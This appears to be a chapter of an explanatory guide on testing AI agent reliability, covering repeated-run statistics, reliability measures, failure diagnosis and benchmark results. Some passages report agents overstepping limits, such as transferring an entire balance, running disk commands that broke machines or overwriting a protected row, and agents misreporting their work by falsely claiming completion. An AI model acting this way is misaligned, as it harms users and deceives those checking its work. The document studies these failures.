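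## Measuring whether success repeats

An agent that completes 51 of 60 deliveries, with one run each, might not complete the same 51 tomorrow. The other nine could be deliveries the agent can never complete, or they could have failed by chance, as any of the 60 might. The tester can find out only by running the same deliveries again.

Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues ran GPT-5 ten times on each of OSWorld's desktop tasks, using a harness called Agent S3. The agent solved about 78% of tasks at least once but only about 36% all ten times, so its results varied between runs on about 42% of tasks. In a later test with three runs per task, the same agent succeeded in 57.6% of runs. If its average was similar in the ten-run test, it succeeded about half the time on the tasks where its results varied. Newer agents solve more OSWorld tasks than GPT-5 did.

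### Comparing runs task by task

Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues then changed one condition at a time to see what made success more repeatable. They ran each task three times per condition and counted it as consistently solved if all three runs succeeded. The share of consistently solved tasks is called pass^3.

If a new setting fixes 20 tasks and breaks 20 others, the overall score stays the same, but anyone who relied on the broken 20 is worse off. To detect such changes, the researchers used two paired tests, which compare each task's results under the old and new settings.

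McNemar's test looks only at tasks that switched. If b tasks became consistently solved and c tasks stopped being so, then

χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

If the setting makes no difference, switches in either direction are equally likely, and χ² exceeds 3.84 only about 5% of the time. If 40 tasks improve and 20 get worse, χ² is 400/60, or 6.7, which would be unlikely to arise by chance. If 110 improve and 90 get worse, the net gain is still 20, but χ² is only 2.0.

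McNemar's test does not count a task that goes from one success in three attempts to two. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test includes such partial changes. It ranks the changes in each task's number of successes by size, then compares the ranks of the improvements with those of the declines.

### Removing the randomness

For each token, a model calculates how likely every possible continuation is, then draws one at random according to those probabilities. At a setting called temperature zero, it always takes the most likely one. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues tested three small open models at this setting, using software that keeps a model's output from depending on what else the server is processing.

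| | Success rate, normal (%) | All three runs, normal (%) | Success rate, deterministic (%) | All three runs, deterministic (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 32.9 | 22.2 | 29.3 | 16.6 |
| OpenCUA | 22.6 | 12.5 | 25.9 | 18.0 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 25.3 | 15.2 | 29.0 | 20.5 |

Two models became more reliable and one became less reliable. Pass^3 stayed 8 to 13 points below the success rate, whereas the two would have been equal if all runs of each task had had the same outcome. The computer's behavior presumably still varied between runs. If a window opens half a second late, for example, the model gets a different screenshot and can act differently from then on.

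The researchers also gave each agent a fixed plan to follow in every run. Compared with normal runs, this raised OpenCUA's pass^3 to 18.8% but left Qwen's almost unchanged at 21.9%. The effect of turning down the temperature depends on the model, so a developer who hopes to make an agent dependable this way should test it first.

### A different wallpaper

For the larger models, Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues varied the desktop's wallpaper, cursor size, icons, dock position and time zone. They compared three runs on the normal desktop with a set of one normal run and two runs on altered desktops.

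After cosmetic changes, Claude Sonnet 4.6's pass^3 fell from 0.612 to 0.557, a net loss of 20 consistently solved tasks. GPT-5's net loss of 10 was not statistically significant, and Kimi K2.5 lost one. The researchers conclude that cosmetic changes reduce reliability, but most of the evidence comes from one model.

The computer's time zone also matters for some jobs. If the café asks for delivery "tomorrow", a computer set to Tokyo time may give the agent a different date from one set to London time.

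### How much clearer instructions help

Vague instructions had a larger effect. Some had two plausible meanings, but the checker accepted only one. One OSWorld task was to make Times New Roman the default font. GPT-5 changed the default for the open document, but the checker tested the program's default for all future documents. In another task, Kimi added the note "APP" to a slide as a comment, but the checker looked for it in the speaker notes.

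To measure this, Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues had GPT-5 read each task's checking program and add any missing requirements to the instruction. They also gave the agent up to five retries after a failure. In one version, they told the agent only that it had failed. In the other, a model playing the user also explained what was wrong.

| Pass^3 | Original instruction | Clarified instruction | Retries without explanation | Retries with feedback |
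|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.454 | 0.576 | 0.557 | 0.632 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.612 | 0.673 | 0.668 | 0.706 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.357 | 0.382 | 0.496 | 0.634 |

For GPT-5, the reported numbers of tasks gained fit a starting value of about 0.443 better than the printed 0.454. The difference is only four tasks, so it doesn't affect the overall conclusion.

These gains are larger than a user could expect without information from the grader, which all three methods used. Some of the clarifications changed the request to fit a faulty test. In one task, the user asked for five addresses, but the checker accepted only three. The clarified instruction asked for three, and the agent then succeeded in all three runs, up from none. The researchers corrected 25 of the 361 instructions by hand because the rewriting had made the task impossible or given away the answer.

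The feedback could be more precise than any a real user would give. When Claude changed the wrong screen setting, the simulated user named the exact system key it should have changed and the value to enter. Even a retry without explanation depends on the grader to detect that the first attempt failed, and an agent working on the supplier's portal may not find out that it has failed.

Clear instructions are the part of this that a company can copy. It writes its own check for the delivery job, so it already knows what the agent has to get right. "Move the café's delivery to Tuesday" could become:

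"Move the café's delivery to Tuesday 15 December 2026. Change the date on the supplier's portal first, then in the customer record and the shared calendar, and then send the café one email to confirm. If the portal refuses the date or shows a fee, stop and ask."

Someone has to write this only once, as a template for every delivery. It won't cover unclear requests, such as an email asking for "early next week", so the agent should ask the café about those.

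### Learning from earlier runs

An agent may also succeed in one run and fail in the next because it tries a different approach. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues had a model compare successful and failed runs of the same task and write a plan for later runs. Starting from the clarified instructions, two rounds raised GPT-5's pass^3 from 0.576 to 0.651 and Kimi's from 0.382 to 0.424. Claude's fell from 0.673 to 0.632 after the first round, then rose to 0.662 after the second. The researchers suspect the reason is that Claude often works through code, whose effects the comparing model couldn't see on the screen.

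These plans also relied on the grader to label the earlier runs. A company that keeps notes on using the portal should test each new version of the notes as it would test a new model, because advice that helps one agent can hurt another.

### Twelve measures of reliability

Repeating a task under fixed conditions tests only part of what people expect from a reliable worker. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) draws on how engineers assess aircraft, nuclear plants and other dangerous systems. It divides reliability into four dimensions and uses twelve measures, each on a scale from 0 to 1.

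| Dimension | Measure | What it captures |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Whether runs of a task all succeed or all fail |
| | Types of action | Whether runs use the same mix of actions |
| | Order of actions | Whether runs take them in the same order |
| | Resources | How much cost, time and number of calls vary |
| Robustness | Faults | Success when tools fail |
| | Environment | Success when data formats or tool interfaces change |
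| | Prompt | Success when someone rewords the instruction |
| Predictability | Calibration | Whether 80% confidence means 80% success |
| | Discrimination | Whether confidence is higher on successes than on failures |
| | Brier score | Both of these in one number |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks without a broken rule |
| | Harm | How mild the violations are when they happen |

Most of the formulas are simple:

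- Robustness = success rate under the change / normal success rate, with a maximum of 1.
- Brier score = 1 − the average of (c − y)², where c is the agent's confidence, and y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure.
- Safety = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation × average severity of the violations).

An agent whose success rate drops from 80% to 72% when someone rewords its instructions scores 0.90 on prompt robustness. An agent that is 90% confident loses 0.01 if it succeeds and 0.81 if it fails. If 4% of tasks involve a violation, with an average severity of 0.5, the safety score is 0.98.

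The 0.98 is an example of why Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall score, which averages the other three dimensions. An agent that once sent an oven to a fraudster would still have an excellent average score.

Not every buyer needs every measure. The company moving deliveries has little reason to mind if two runs reach the same correct result through different steps, although an auditor might.

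### A corrected formula

Readers found a mistake in how an earlier preprint of the study calculated outcome consistency, and Rabanser and colleagues have since replaced the formula. Suppose a tester runs a task K times and a share p̂ of the runs succeeds. The preprint scored the task as

1 − s² / (p̂(1 − p̂))

where s² is the sample variance of the results. For results that are either 1 or 0, s² equals p̂(1 − p̂) × K/(K − 1). The success rate therefore cancels out, and every task with mixed results scores 1 − K/(K − 1), or −1/(K − 1). The new version averages (2p̂ − 1)² over all tasks. With five runs, the two compare like this:

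| Successes in five runs | Preprint formula | Corrected formula |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 5 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 or 4 | −0.25 | 0.36 |
| 2 or 3 | −0.25 | 0.04 |

Under the preprint formula, an agent's score depended only on the share of tasks with unanimous results. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan reported outcome consistency scores of 30% to 75% in *New Paper*, their summary of the preprint. If those scores came from the formula as printed, the agents had unanimous results on 44% to 80% of tasks. Comparing the reported scores with scores from the corrected formula could be misleading.

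The corrected formula tends to give scores that are too high when there are few runs. If an agent's true chance of success on a task is p, its expected score over K runs is (2p − 1)² + 4p(1 − p)/K. An agent that succeeds at random half the time should score 0, but with five runs it scores 0.2 on average. Scores from studies with different numbers of runs are therefore not comparable.

Outcome consistency is also high for agents that fail consistently. An agent that never completes a task scores 1, and its score falls towards 0 if it improves until it succeeds half the time. Someone who wants to delegate work should read outcome consistency alongside the success rate, or use pass^k, which counts only repeated success.

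### Has reliability improved less than accuracy?

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models on two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. The models ranged from early 2024 releases, such as Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4 Turbo, to spring 2026 releases, such as Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. GAIA has 165 questions that require web searches, files and code. The researchers used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench because an earlier review had found errors in the other 24.

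The researchers ran each task five times, at temperature zero where the provider allowed it. They used GPT-4o to reword each instruction five ways, with typos and abbreviations like those of real users. They also made tools fail, changed the format of dates and field names, and prompted each agent afterwards to report its confidence.

Over the 24 months, accuracy rose steadily on both benchmarks. Overall reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Within that total, the measures moved differently:

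- Outcome consistency stayed low. Agents chose similar types of action from run to run, but in varying order. Small models were often at least as consistent as large ones.
- Rewording an instruction made little difference to most leading models on τ-bench, but several did much worse on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that τ-bench leaves an agent fewer ways to act on a misreading.
- Newer models estimated their overall success rate better, but on GAIA they did not get better at telling which answers were wrong. On τ-bench, confidence told users almost nothing about which tasks had failed, except with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7, where it helped a little.
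- Recent models broke far fewer rules. Wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation.

A company that wants to check only the deliveries its agent is unsure about should first test whether those are the ones that fail.

The main finding that reliability lags behind accuracy is plausible, but the size of the gap depends heavily on the measures used. Outcome consistency can fall when agents begin to solve tasks they used to fail every time. Robustness cannot exceed 1, and most models already scored close to that for faults and format changes, so those scores had little room to rise.

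The fault test was also milder than its 20% fault rate per tool call suggests. In the study's pseudocode, the test software retries a faulty call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of recovery. The agent sees an error only if all three retries fail, which happens in 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3, or 2.1%, of calls. In a run with ten calls, it would see no errors about 81% of the time. High scores on this test are therefore weak evidence of how an agent handles a portal that stays down. When Iannillo and colleagues injected lasting faults into MCP tools, scores fell by more than half.

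Rabanser and colleagues call their findings tentative and give reasons the findings could be wrong. They think each tenfold cut in unreliability will be about as hard as the one before, so they don't expect the trend in their preprint to continue in a straight line, which would make agents fully reliable within three years. For high-stakes autonomous work, they would keep worrying about which tasks fail until accuracy reached 99.9% to 99.999%.

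Neither benchmark involves clicking through somebody else's business software, and the study used only one harness for each. According to the study's online dashboard, Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the same agent can have very different reliability profiles on different kinds of task. A company can use the study's measures, but it has to run them on its own deliveries.

### Three hundred deliveries without a failure

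Suppose the company wants to be confident that fewer than 1% of deliveries go wrong. If the true failure rate is f and the runs are independent, the chance of n runs without a failure is (1 − f)ⁿ. To rule out a failure rate of 1% or more with 95% confidence, the tester needs enough runs that an agent with a 1% failure rate would get through all of them at most 5% of the time:

0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 = 298.1

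The agent therefore has to complete 299 runs without a single failure. A handy approximation is to divide 3 by the failure rate.

| Failure rate to rule out | Runs needed with no failures | Runs needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | About 4,740 |

Aggarwal and colleagues found that GPT-6 Astra cost $7.39 per task on long office tasks. At that price, 299 runs would cost about $2,200, and 2,995 runs about $22,000. Moving a delivery is a shorter job, so it should cost less.

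An agent's true failure rate has to be well below the limit for it to have a good chance of passing. With a true failure rate of 0.5%, it would complete 299 runs without a failure only 22% of the time. With a rate of 0.1%, it would do so 74% of the time.

The tester must decide before starting how many runs to do and how many failures to allow. Almost any agent would eventually pass if the tester could restart the count after each failure and report only the final clean series. But if the developer fixes the agent after a failure, the count has to start again because the earlier runs tested a different version.

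### Why 300 runs of one delivery are not enough

The calculation assumes that each run is sampled independently from the work the agent will do. Repeated runs of one delivery don't meet this assumption, and neither do repeated runs of one DigiWorld configuration.

Suppose the agent always fails on 5% of deliveries, say those with two items on separate vans, and always succeeds on the rest. In a test of 300 different deliveries, it would almost certainly fail several times. But if the tester chose ten deliveries and ran each 30 times, there would be a 60% chance (0.95 to the tenth power) that none of the ten was of the difficult kind, and the agent would then succeed in all 300 runs.

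In that extreme case, the 300 runs provide only as much evidence as ten would. Ten deliveries without a failure show, with 95% confidence, only that the agent fails on fewer than 26% of deliveries.

Real agents are less extreme, because repeated runs of a task vary somewhat. Statisticians describe how alike they are with a correlation ρ, which is 0 if the runs are independent and 1 if they always end the same way. For estimating the average success rate, n runs with m runs per task are worth about

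n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent runs. With 300 runs, 30 per delivery and a ρ of 0.5, that comes to 300/15.5, or about 19.

Agents' rankings also vary with the sample of tasks and its mix of difficulties, as *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) points out. An agent may seem better overall only because it suits the chosen tasks.

Runs can also depend on each other in other ways. If the tester does all 300 runs in one morning, the runs share the same version of the portal and the same server load, so it is better to spread them over several days.

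### A test plan for repeated runs

A company needs to test the agent on many different deliveries to estimate how often it fails, and to repeat the same delivery to learn whether a particular failure happens every time or only sometimes. It can run both kinds of test on its replica of the four systems.

1. **Choose the deliveries.** Take 300 at random from last year's requests, so that common and rare kinds appear in their usual proportions. Run each one once. Test the known difficult cases, such as a portal that hangs, separately, because adding extra ones would distort the average.
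2. **Repeat some of them.** Pick 30 of the 300 at random and run each five times from the same starting state. If the agent fails on a delivery one time in five, five runs will reveal this 67% of the time and ten runs 89%.
3. **Change one thing at a time.** Run the same 30 deliveries five times with reworded emails, five times with a new page layout and five times with dates in another format. Raj, Krishna and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency as a Testable Property*, develop statistical methods for such tests, in which the meaning has to stay the same. A person should therefore read the rewordings, since "Tuesday" and "early next week" are different requests.
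4. **Run the unchanged set again.** Some deliveries will switch between success and failure by chance. A second unchanged set shows how many.
5. **Compare delivery by delivery,** using a paired test.

Steps 2 to 4 take 750 runs on top of the first 300. The results might look like this:

| The same 30 deliveries | All five runs succeeded | Some succeeded | None succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 24 | 5 | 1 |
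| Unchanged, again | 23 | 6 | 1 |
| Reworded emails | 17 | 12 | 1 |
| New page layout | 22 | 7 | 1 |
| Dates in another format | 23 | 4 | 3 |

In this invented example, the reworded emails are the main problem. Suppose that with them, the agent stopped consistently solving eight deliveries and started consistently solving one other. With so few switches, the tester should use the exact form of McNemar's test, which treats each switch as a coin toss. If the rewording had no effect, a split at least this uneven, in either direction, would occur about 4% of the time, so the rewording probably mattered. With 30 deliveries, the test can detect only large effects. Even if every switch went in the same direction, at least six would be needed to reach the usual 5% threshold.

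The new date format hardly changes the first column, but two more deliveries now fail every time. Perhaps the agent reads 10/12 as 12 October. A significance test would miss this, but a developer who opened those ten runs would probably find the cause quickly. The test report should therefore list the result for each delivery and link to its runs.

The company also has to decide how long the results stay valid. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes that banks tie any reliability claim to one deployment, meaning a particular model, harness, set of tools, set of permissions and operating environment. The claim would hold for a limited period, and a model update or an added permission could end it early. A bank could not make the claim if the agent failed a safety requirement, however good its average results were.

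A sensible rule for the delivery agent would be to repeat the 30 deliveries after any change to the harness, the instructions or the portal, and the full 300 after a change of model. If the agent changes another café's order even once, the company should stop using it for deliveries until someone finds out why.

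## Finding out why a long task failed

Repeating a test can show that an agent fails on the same two deliveries every time, but someone has to read the logs to learn why. A run may have hundreds of steps, and the visible error often comes long after the step that caused it. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) describes tracing such runs by hand as prohibitively expensive and often inconsistent, and warns that model judges can be unreliable on long runs. Following a fixed procedure makes the reading more consistent, whether a person or a model does it.

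### Tracing a failure back to its start

The reviewer should first confirm that the run really failed, since checkers sometimes reject correct work. After that:

1. **List the candidates.** Start from what is wrong in the final data and note every earlier mistake that could have led to it. A false belief in the agent's reasoning counts as much as a wrong click.
2. **Test each one.** Find out whether a later step fixed it, and whether an unbroken chain of causes connects it to the failure. *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem* (2026) has a model do this on its third reading of a run, with quotations from the log for both answers.
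3. **Take the earliest survivor.** *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) tells its model to ignore later steps that only repeat or amplify a mistake, and to prefer the first step where the agent had enough information to act correctly but didn't.
4. **Ask whether the agent could have noticed.** Look only at what was in the model's prompt at that step.
5. **Mark the later damage separately.** Note when the failure became irreversible and when the first sign of it appeared.
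6. **Rerun from just before the mistake,** on the replica, with only that mistake corrected. Do this several times, because one success could be luck.

Suppose the café can take its delivery on Tuesday, but only after 11:00, when someone is there to sign for it.

| Step | What happens | Role in the failure |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | The agent reads the café's email, including the time | None |
| 15 | The harness shortens the history, and the summary keeps the date but drops the time | Cause |
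| 22 | The agent picks the slot from 08:00 to 10:00, although 12:00 to 14:00 is free | First wrong action |
| 24 | The supplier confirms the slot and allows no more changes | Point of no return |
| 31 | The agent tells the café to expect the van between 8 and 10 | First sign the café can see |

By step 22, the harness had already removed the time from the model's prompt, and the agent could have noticed only by opening the email again. A reviewer who stopped at that step would miss this and conclude that the model ignores instructions. The developer should therefore keep the café's conditions in the ledger. If the agent picks the later slot in nearly every rerun with the time restored, the diagnosis is probably right.

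*LongRCA Bench* (2026) tests how well models find the earliest decisive error, using 1,140 failed runs that people reviewed in full. The runs average about 156 steps, so a large part of the log may come after that error.

### Seven kinds of failure

| Kind | What the log contains | What usually helps |
|---|---|---|
| Perception and grounding | The agent names the right control but clicks beside it, or misreads a value | Page structure instead of coordinates, or a lower screen resolution |
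| Misunderstanding the software | The click lands as intended, but the agent expected a different result | A short guide to the application, or an API |
| Lost constraint | An early step contains a condition that later reasoning omits | A list of requirements outside the model's history |
| Missed change | A message or record changes, and the plan stays the same | Rereading the sources before each write |
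| Guessing instead of asking | A value appears in an action, but nowhere earlier in the log | A source for every value, and an easy way to ask |
| Skipped verification | The agent declares success right after its last write | Code that reads the result back before the run can end |
| Pursuing an infeasible goal | Refusals or errors, followed by more forceful attempts | A feasibility check, and a rule to stop after a refusal |

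Failures that look similar in the logs can need different fixes. In one task from *OSWORLD 2.0*, the agent had to close a pop-up that kept moving across a hotel site. It clicked where the close button had been in the screenshot, but the pop-up had since moved. A model with better vision would also miss, even though the failure looks like a grounding error. The agent needed a faster way to act, or a command that finds the button by name.

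*UI-CUBE* (Cristescu, Park and colleagues, 2025) describes several errors that a developer could look for in a supplier's portal. Agents clicked the right day in the wrong month, and in unfamiliar applications they didn't know what unlabeled icons did. They lost their place when repeating a procedure for many items. Some kept scrolling down when the content they needed was further up. When copying data, they "corrected" the original or invented values for fields that should have stayed empty.

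Two agents can also fail the same task for different reasons. In OSWorld 2.0's purchase-order task, where the manager's instructions change during the run, GPT-5.5 edited the spreadsheet's underlying file and overwrote a protected row. Claude Opus 4.7 kept the row intact but missed an approval. A safer way to write to the spreadsheet would have helped GPT-5.5, and checking for new approvals before submitting would have helped Opus.

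A visa application task in the same benchmark tests whether the agent asks for a document it needs. The applicant's bank certificate shows $12,000, but the programme costs $18,000. Weaker agents submitted incomplete applications. In a better run, the agent stopped before signing and asked for a new certificate. It asked again when one arrived in a hidden folder with the same account number and deposit date as the old one.

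When counting failures by kind, a company should count only the first cause in each run. Otherwise skipped verification will dominate the count, because a final check would have caught most other mistakes. OSWorld 2.0 used GPT-5.5 to label the runs of four models, and people verified the labels. Between 75% and 83% of each model's runs ended too early or with a false claim of completion. This is weak evidence of where those runs first went wrong, but it suggests that adding a final check is a good first step, since it can catch several kinds of mistake.

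### A reimbursement claim in 493 steps

In OSWorld 2.0's expense task, the agent had to claim the costs of a conference and a talk. It had read the policy's account codes by step 9 and started looking in the inbox for receipts at step 10. At step 139 it opened an earlier claim to find the employee number, which appeared nowhere else. It compared the receipts with the bank charges at step 249, ran a script to build three attachments at step 274, and submitted the form at step 492. The claim lost points because the daily allowance had the wrong location and images were missing.

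These two faults need separate diagnoses. The images probably went missing when the script built the attachments, and the agent could have noticed by opening the files and comparing them with a list of the evidence. The wrong location is harder to trace. The developers attribute lost details in this task to memory, because agents often keep early findings only in their compressed reasoning. A reviewer could test that by searching the log for the last correct mention of the location. If there is one, the agent lost the information later; otherwise, it probably misread the policy or a receipt, and a better memory wouldn't help.

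The developers conclude that, across all 108 tasks, agents are weakest when they must recover unstated information, track many items, resolve conflicts or keep up with changes. They base this on reading runs to see whether each agent reached a difficulty and failed because of it. The raw scores support this conclusion less strongly. Claude Opus 4.7 averaged a partial score of 50.4% on tasks with unstated information and 52.5% on tasks with many items, compared with about 49% overall. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each fully completed three of the ten tasks that change during the run, more than twice their overall rates.

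Every model spent less than 7% of its effort on recovery and repair. That would be fine if the agents made few mistakes, but they left most tasks unfinished or wrong, so they clearly missed errors that needed repair. *When to Intervene?* (2026) found that repairing only some errors hardly helps. Among 727 runs that contained errors, agents completed 60.0% of those where they recovered from every error, 20.6% where they recovered from none, and 18.0% where they recovered from only some. Part of the difference may be because errors in easier tasks are easier to fix.

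OSWorld 2.0 also classifies wavering between code and clicking as a failure mode in itself. MiniMax M3, which spent 24% of its effort on retries and changes of approach, scored zero on 45% of tasks. GPT-5.5, which mostly used code, scored zero on 19%. However, MiniMax M3 is a much weaker model, and an agent that is stuck has good reason to try something else. A developer can test whether wavering hurts performance by allowing only one approach on a few tasks and comparing the results.

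Completion fell as tasks got longer:

| Tasks completed (%), by time a person needs | Under 45 min | 45–90 | 90–137 | 137–163 | 163–360 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 24.0 | 19.0 | 16.7 | 4.8 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 20.0 | 19.0 | 16.7 | 5.0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12.0 | 14.3 | 8.3 | 9.5 | 0 |
| MiniMax M3 | 8.0 | 9.5 | 4.2 | 0 | 0 |

The group of longest tasks has only 17 tasks, so a model that scored zero on it could still have a true success rate of up to about 18%. The models also date from mid-2026. GPT-6 Astra did much better in Zhou and colleagues' later tests, and its remaining failures may have a different mix of causes.

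### Does every extra step lower the odds?

A popular explanation for failure on long tasks is that errors compound. If an agent gets each step right with probability p, it gets N steps right with probability p^N. At 99% per step, the chance of success falls below one half after 69 steps and is about 4% after 318 steps. Claude Opus 4.7 took an average of 318 steps on OSWorld 2.0 when it could send only one action at a time.

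Opus completed 13.9% of the tasks in that set-up, which would correspond to a 99.4% success rate per step. But the rule failed when the harness was changed to let Opus send several actions at once. Opus then averaged 597 tool calls per task. At 99.4% per call, it would have completed between 2% and 3% of tasks, but it completed 18.2%. A "per step" rate has no fixed meaning because an agent can split the same work into many small actions or a few large ones.

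The rule also assumes that errors are independent. Suppose an agent makes one error per hundred steps on average. If the errors are independent, 37% of hundred-step runs contain no errors, but if they come in bursts of five, 82% contain none. Clustered errors therefore make an error-free run more likely than the rule suggests, while an error rate that rises during the run makes one less likely.

The other doubtful assumption is that no error can be repaired. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) replaces it with a simple model in which a run can recover. With its illustrative values, a clean run picks up an error with a 3% chance at each step, and a run with an error has a 5% chance per step of failing for good. The chance of being free of errors after 100 steps then depends heavily on how often the agent recovers:

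| Chance of recovery per step | Free of errors after 100 steps |
|---|---|
| 0% | 5% |
| 20% | 53% |
| 50% | 73% |

The first row is the compounding rule, 0.97^100. Real agents may come close to it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites an analysis of 2,518 trajectories in which agents seldom noticed their own errors and often never recovered after a first mistake.

*APIFlow-Bench* (2026) tests the same pieces of API work alone and in chains. GPT-5.5 passed 94.9% of the pieces alone. Multiplying that rate over 20 pieces predicts that it would pass about 35% of 20-piece chains, but it passed 72.7%. Part of the gap comes from the grading, because a chain can pass without meeting every check on its earlier pieces.

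*Beyond pass@1* (2026) reports the opposite, based on 23,392 runs with ten models. Average success fell from 76.3% on short tasks to 59.8% on medium ones, and for most of the models the drop was steeper than the rule gives. The paper suggests that agents persist in early mistakes. But success was slightly higher on the longest tasks (52.1%) than on long ones (50.5%), so other differences between the tasks probably matter too.

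The rule works best where someone can measure p directly. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs. The researchers knew the correct move at every step, so they could measure the error rate on a random sample of moves, and it stayed stable as the puzzle grew. Office work has no list of correct moves to check against, and a wrong click may be harmless or ruin the whole job.

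### When short tasks become one long one

*ChainWorld* (Siu, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) joined OSWorld's short desktop tasks into 347 chains of two to four. It kept the original checks and used only sequences in which an earlier task would not spoil a later one. Each agent attempted every chain twice, once with all the tasks in a single prompt and once with them revealed one at a time. Both versions allowed 75 steps per task, but with a single prompt the agent could divide the total as it liked.

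The "rule" columns below show what the compounding rule predicts for whole tasks. Each figure is the share of tasks completed, raised to the second, third or fourth power depending on the chain's length, then averaged over all the chains.

| % | Single prompt: tasks | Chains | Rule | One at a time: tasks | Chains | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 49 | 15 | 14 | 63 | 31 | 26 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 32 | 11 | 5 | 50 | 17 | 14 |
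| Kimi K2.5 | 23 | 5 | 2 | 41 | 10 | 9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 3 | 1 | 23 | 2 | 2 |

The rule's predictions are close and usually a little low, which is expected if some chains are easier than others. But the rule works only with success rates measured inside the chains. *OSWORLD 2.0* reports that frontier agents complete around 80% of the original OSWorld tasks when each is attempted separately. At that rate, agents should complete about 52% of these chains, far more than GPT-5.5 did. The comparison is rough because the harness and the selection of tasks differ. Still, most of the loss seems to come from each task becoming harder within a longer job. A company that tests its agent separately on the portal, the customer record, the calendar and the email could therefore badly overestimate how often it will complete a job that involves all four.

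Revealing tasks one at a time helped three of the four models. Chain length had a less regular effect. With a single prompt, GPT-5.5 completed 24% of two-task chains, 4% of three-task chains and 13% of four-task chains. Each agent attempted each chain only once per version, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

Siu and colleagues also had models label 320 failed runs by their main cause:

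| Main cause (%) | Single prompt | One at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Near miss, such as the right file with a wrong value | 72 | 47 |
| Several tasks started, none finished | 7 | 22 |
| Stuck on the first task | 8 | 12 |
| Almost no effort on later tasks | 1 | 15 |
| Other causes | 12 | 3 |

Results that are nearly correct need exact checks. If an agent declares a later task done after one action or none, splitting up the job won't help. The harness has to reject that claim until it has checked the data.

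### From single controls to business workflows

*UI-CUBE* compares how well agents operate individual controls with how well they finish workflows. Its 136 simple tasks include choosing a date and sorting a table. Its 90 complex tasks include compiling data from several pages and working in imitations of business software such as Salesforce and SAP. Programs check the results at three screen resolutions.

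The five agents completed 67% to 85% of the simple tasks but only 9% to 19% of the complex ones. People who had never used the applications completed 97.9% of the simple tasks and 61.2% of the complex ones. They failed some tasks because they had to type answers in a strict data format, so trained staff would probably complete more of the complex tasks than they did.

Cristescu and colleagues attribute the drop in success from simple to complex tasks to limits in the agents' architecture that better training or prompting would not fix. They didn't test either remedy, and length alone explains part of the drop. On a standard 1080p screen, the best agent completed 91.2% of the simple tasks in about 9 steps each. If errors compounded at the same rate over the roughly 70 steps of a complex task, it would complete 49% of the complex tasks, but it completed 28.4%. Across all five agents, the same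 calculation gives 24% to 51%, while the actual results were 12% to 28%. Something besides length made the complex tasks harder, such as keeping track of many records or applying business rules.

Claude's success on simple tasks also fell at higher screen resolution, from 89.0% at 1024 × 768 to 37.5% at 4K. A developer should therefore repeat a failed run at a lower resolution before concluding that the agent can't plan. Cristescu and colleagues tested models from 2025. They work for UiPath, an automation company whose own agent ranked first.

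### Goals an agent should have questioned

Sometimes an agent's first mistake is starting the task. In *Just Do It!?*, Shayegani, Hines and colleagues (2026) use the term "blind goal-directedness" for the tendency to pursue a goal whether or not it is possible, safe or sensible. They wrote 90 desktop tasks to provoke this behavior and gave nine models up to 15 steps per task. A model judged whether the agent set out to do the wrong thing and whether it succeeded.

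| Pattern | Example | Set out to do it | Did it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignoring context | Posting a file's text as a comment, although it contains a death threat | 81.1% | 52.5% |
| Guessing | Repaying a debt without knowing the amount | 74.0% | 42.6% |
| Contradictory or impossible goal | Creating a 20,000 GB partition on a 54 GB disk | 87.4% | 28.9% |
| All | | 80.8% | 41.3% |

In the debt example, one agent transferred the whole account balance of $2,350. In the partition example, some agents failed using the graphical interface and then turned to powerful disk commands, which sometimes left the machine unable to start.

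The rates don't estimate how often this happens in ordinary work, because the researchers refined the tasks until they reliably provoked it. The judge also flagged too many runs with impossible goals. When people reviewed a sample of those flagged runs, they found that only 70% were blind. In some of the others, the agent had begun the task, noticed the problem and stopped. The models tested are old by now, with GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 among the newest.

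Prompting helped some models more than others. Telling the agent to consider safety, feasibility and context lowered the average from 80.8% to 65.2%, and asking it to pause and reflect before each step lowered the average to 61.4%. With the second prompt, Claude Opus 4 fell from 63.3% to 21.1%, while one small model got slightly worse.

The logs help explain why a prompt isn't enough. In one run, o4-mini noted that a command would let anyone read and change the user's confidential files, named a safer setting, and typed the original command anyway. Claude Sonnet 4 recognised that a partition was far too big for the disk but decided to continue because the user had asked for it. Both agents had already noticed the problem, so another warning might not have changed anything.

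If an agent keeps trying to book a Tuesday after the portal refuses it, the reviewer should check whether the agent's reasoning mentions the refusal. If it doesn't, a clearer error message may be enough. If it does, the harness should block further booking attempts until the café or a colleague chooses another day.

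## How far agents get at the end of 2026

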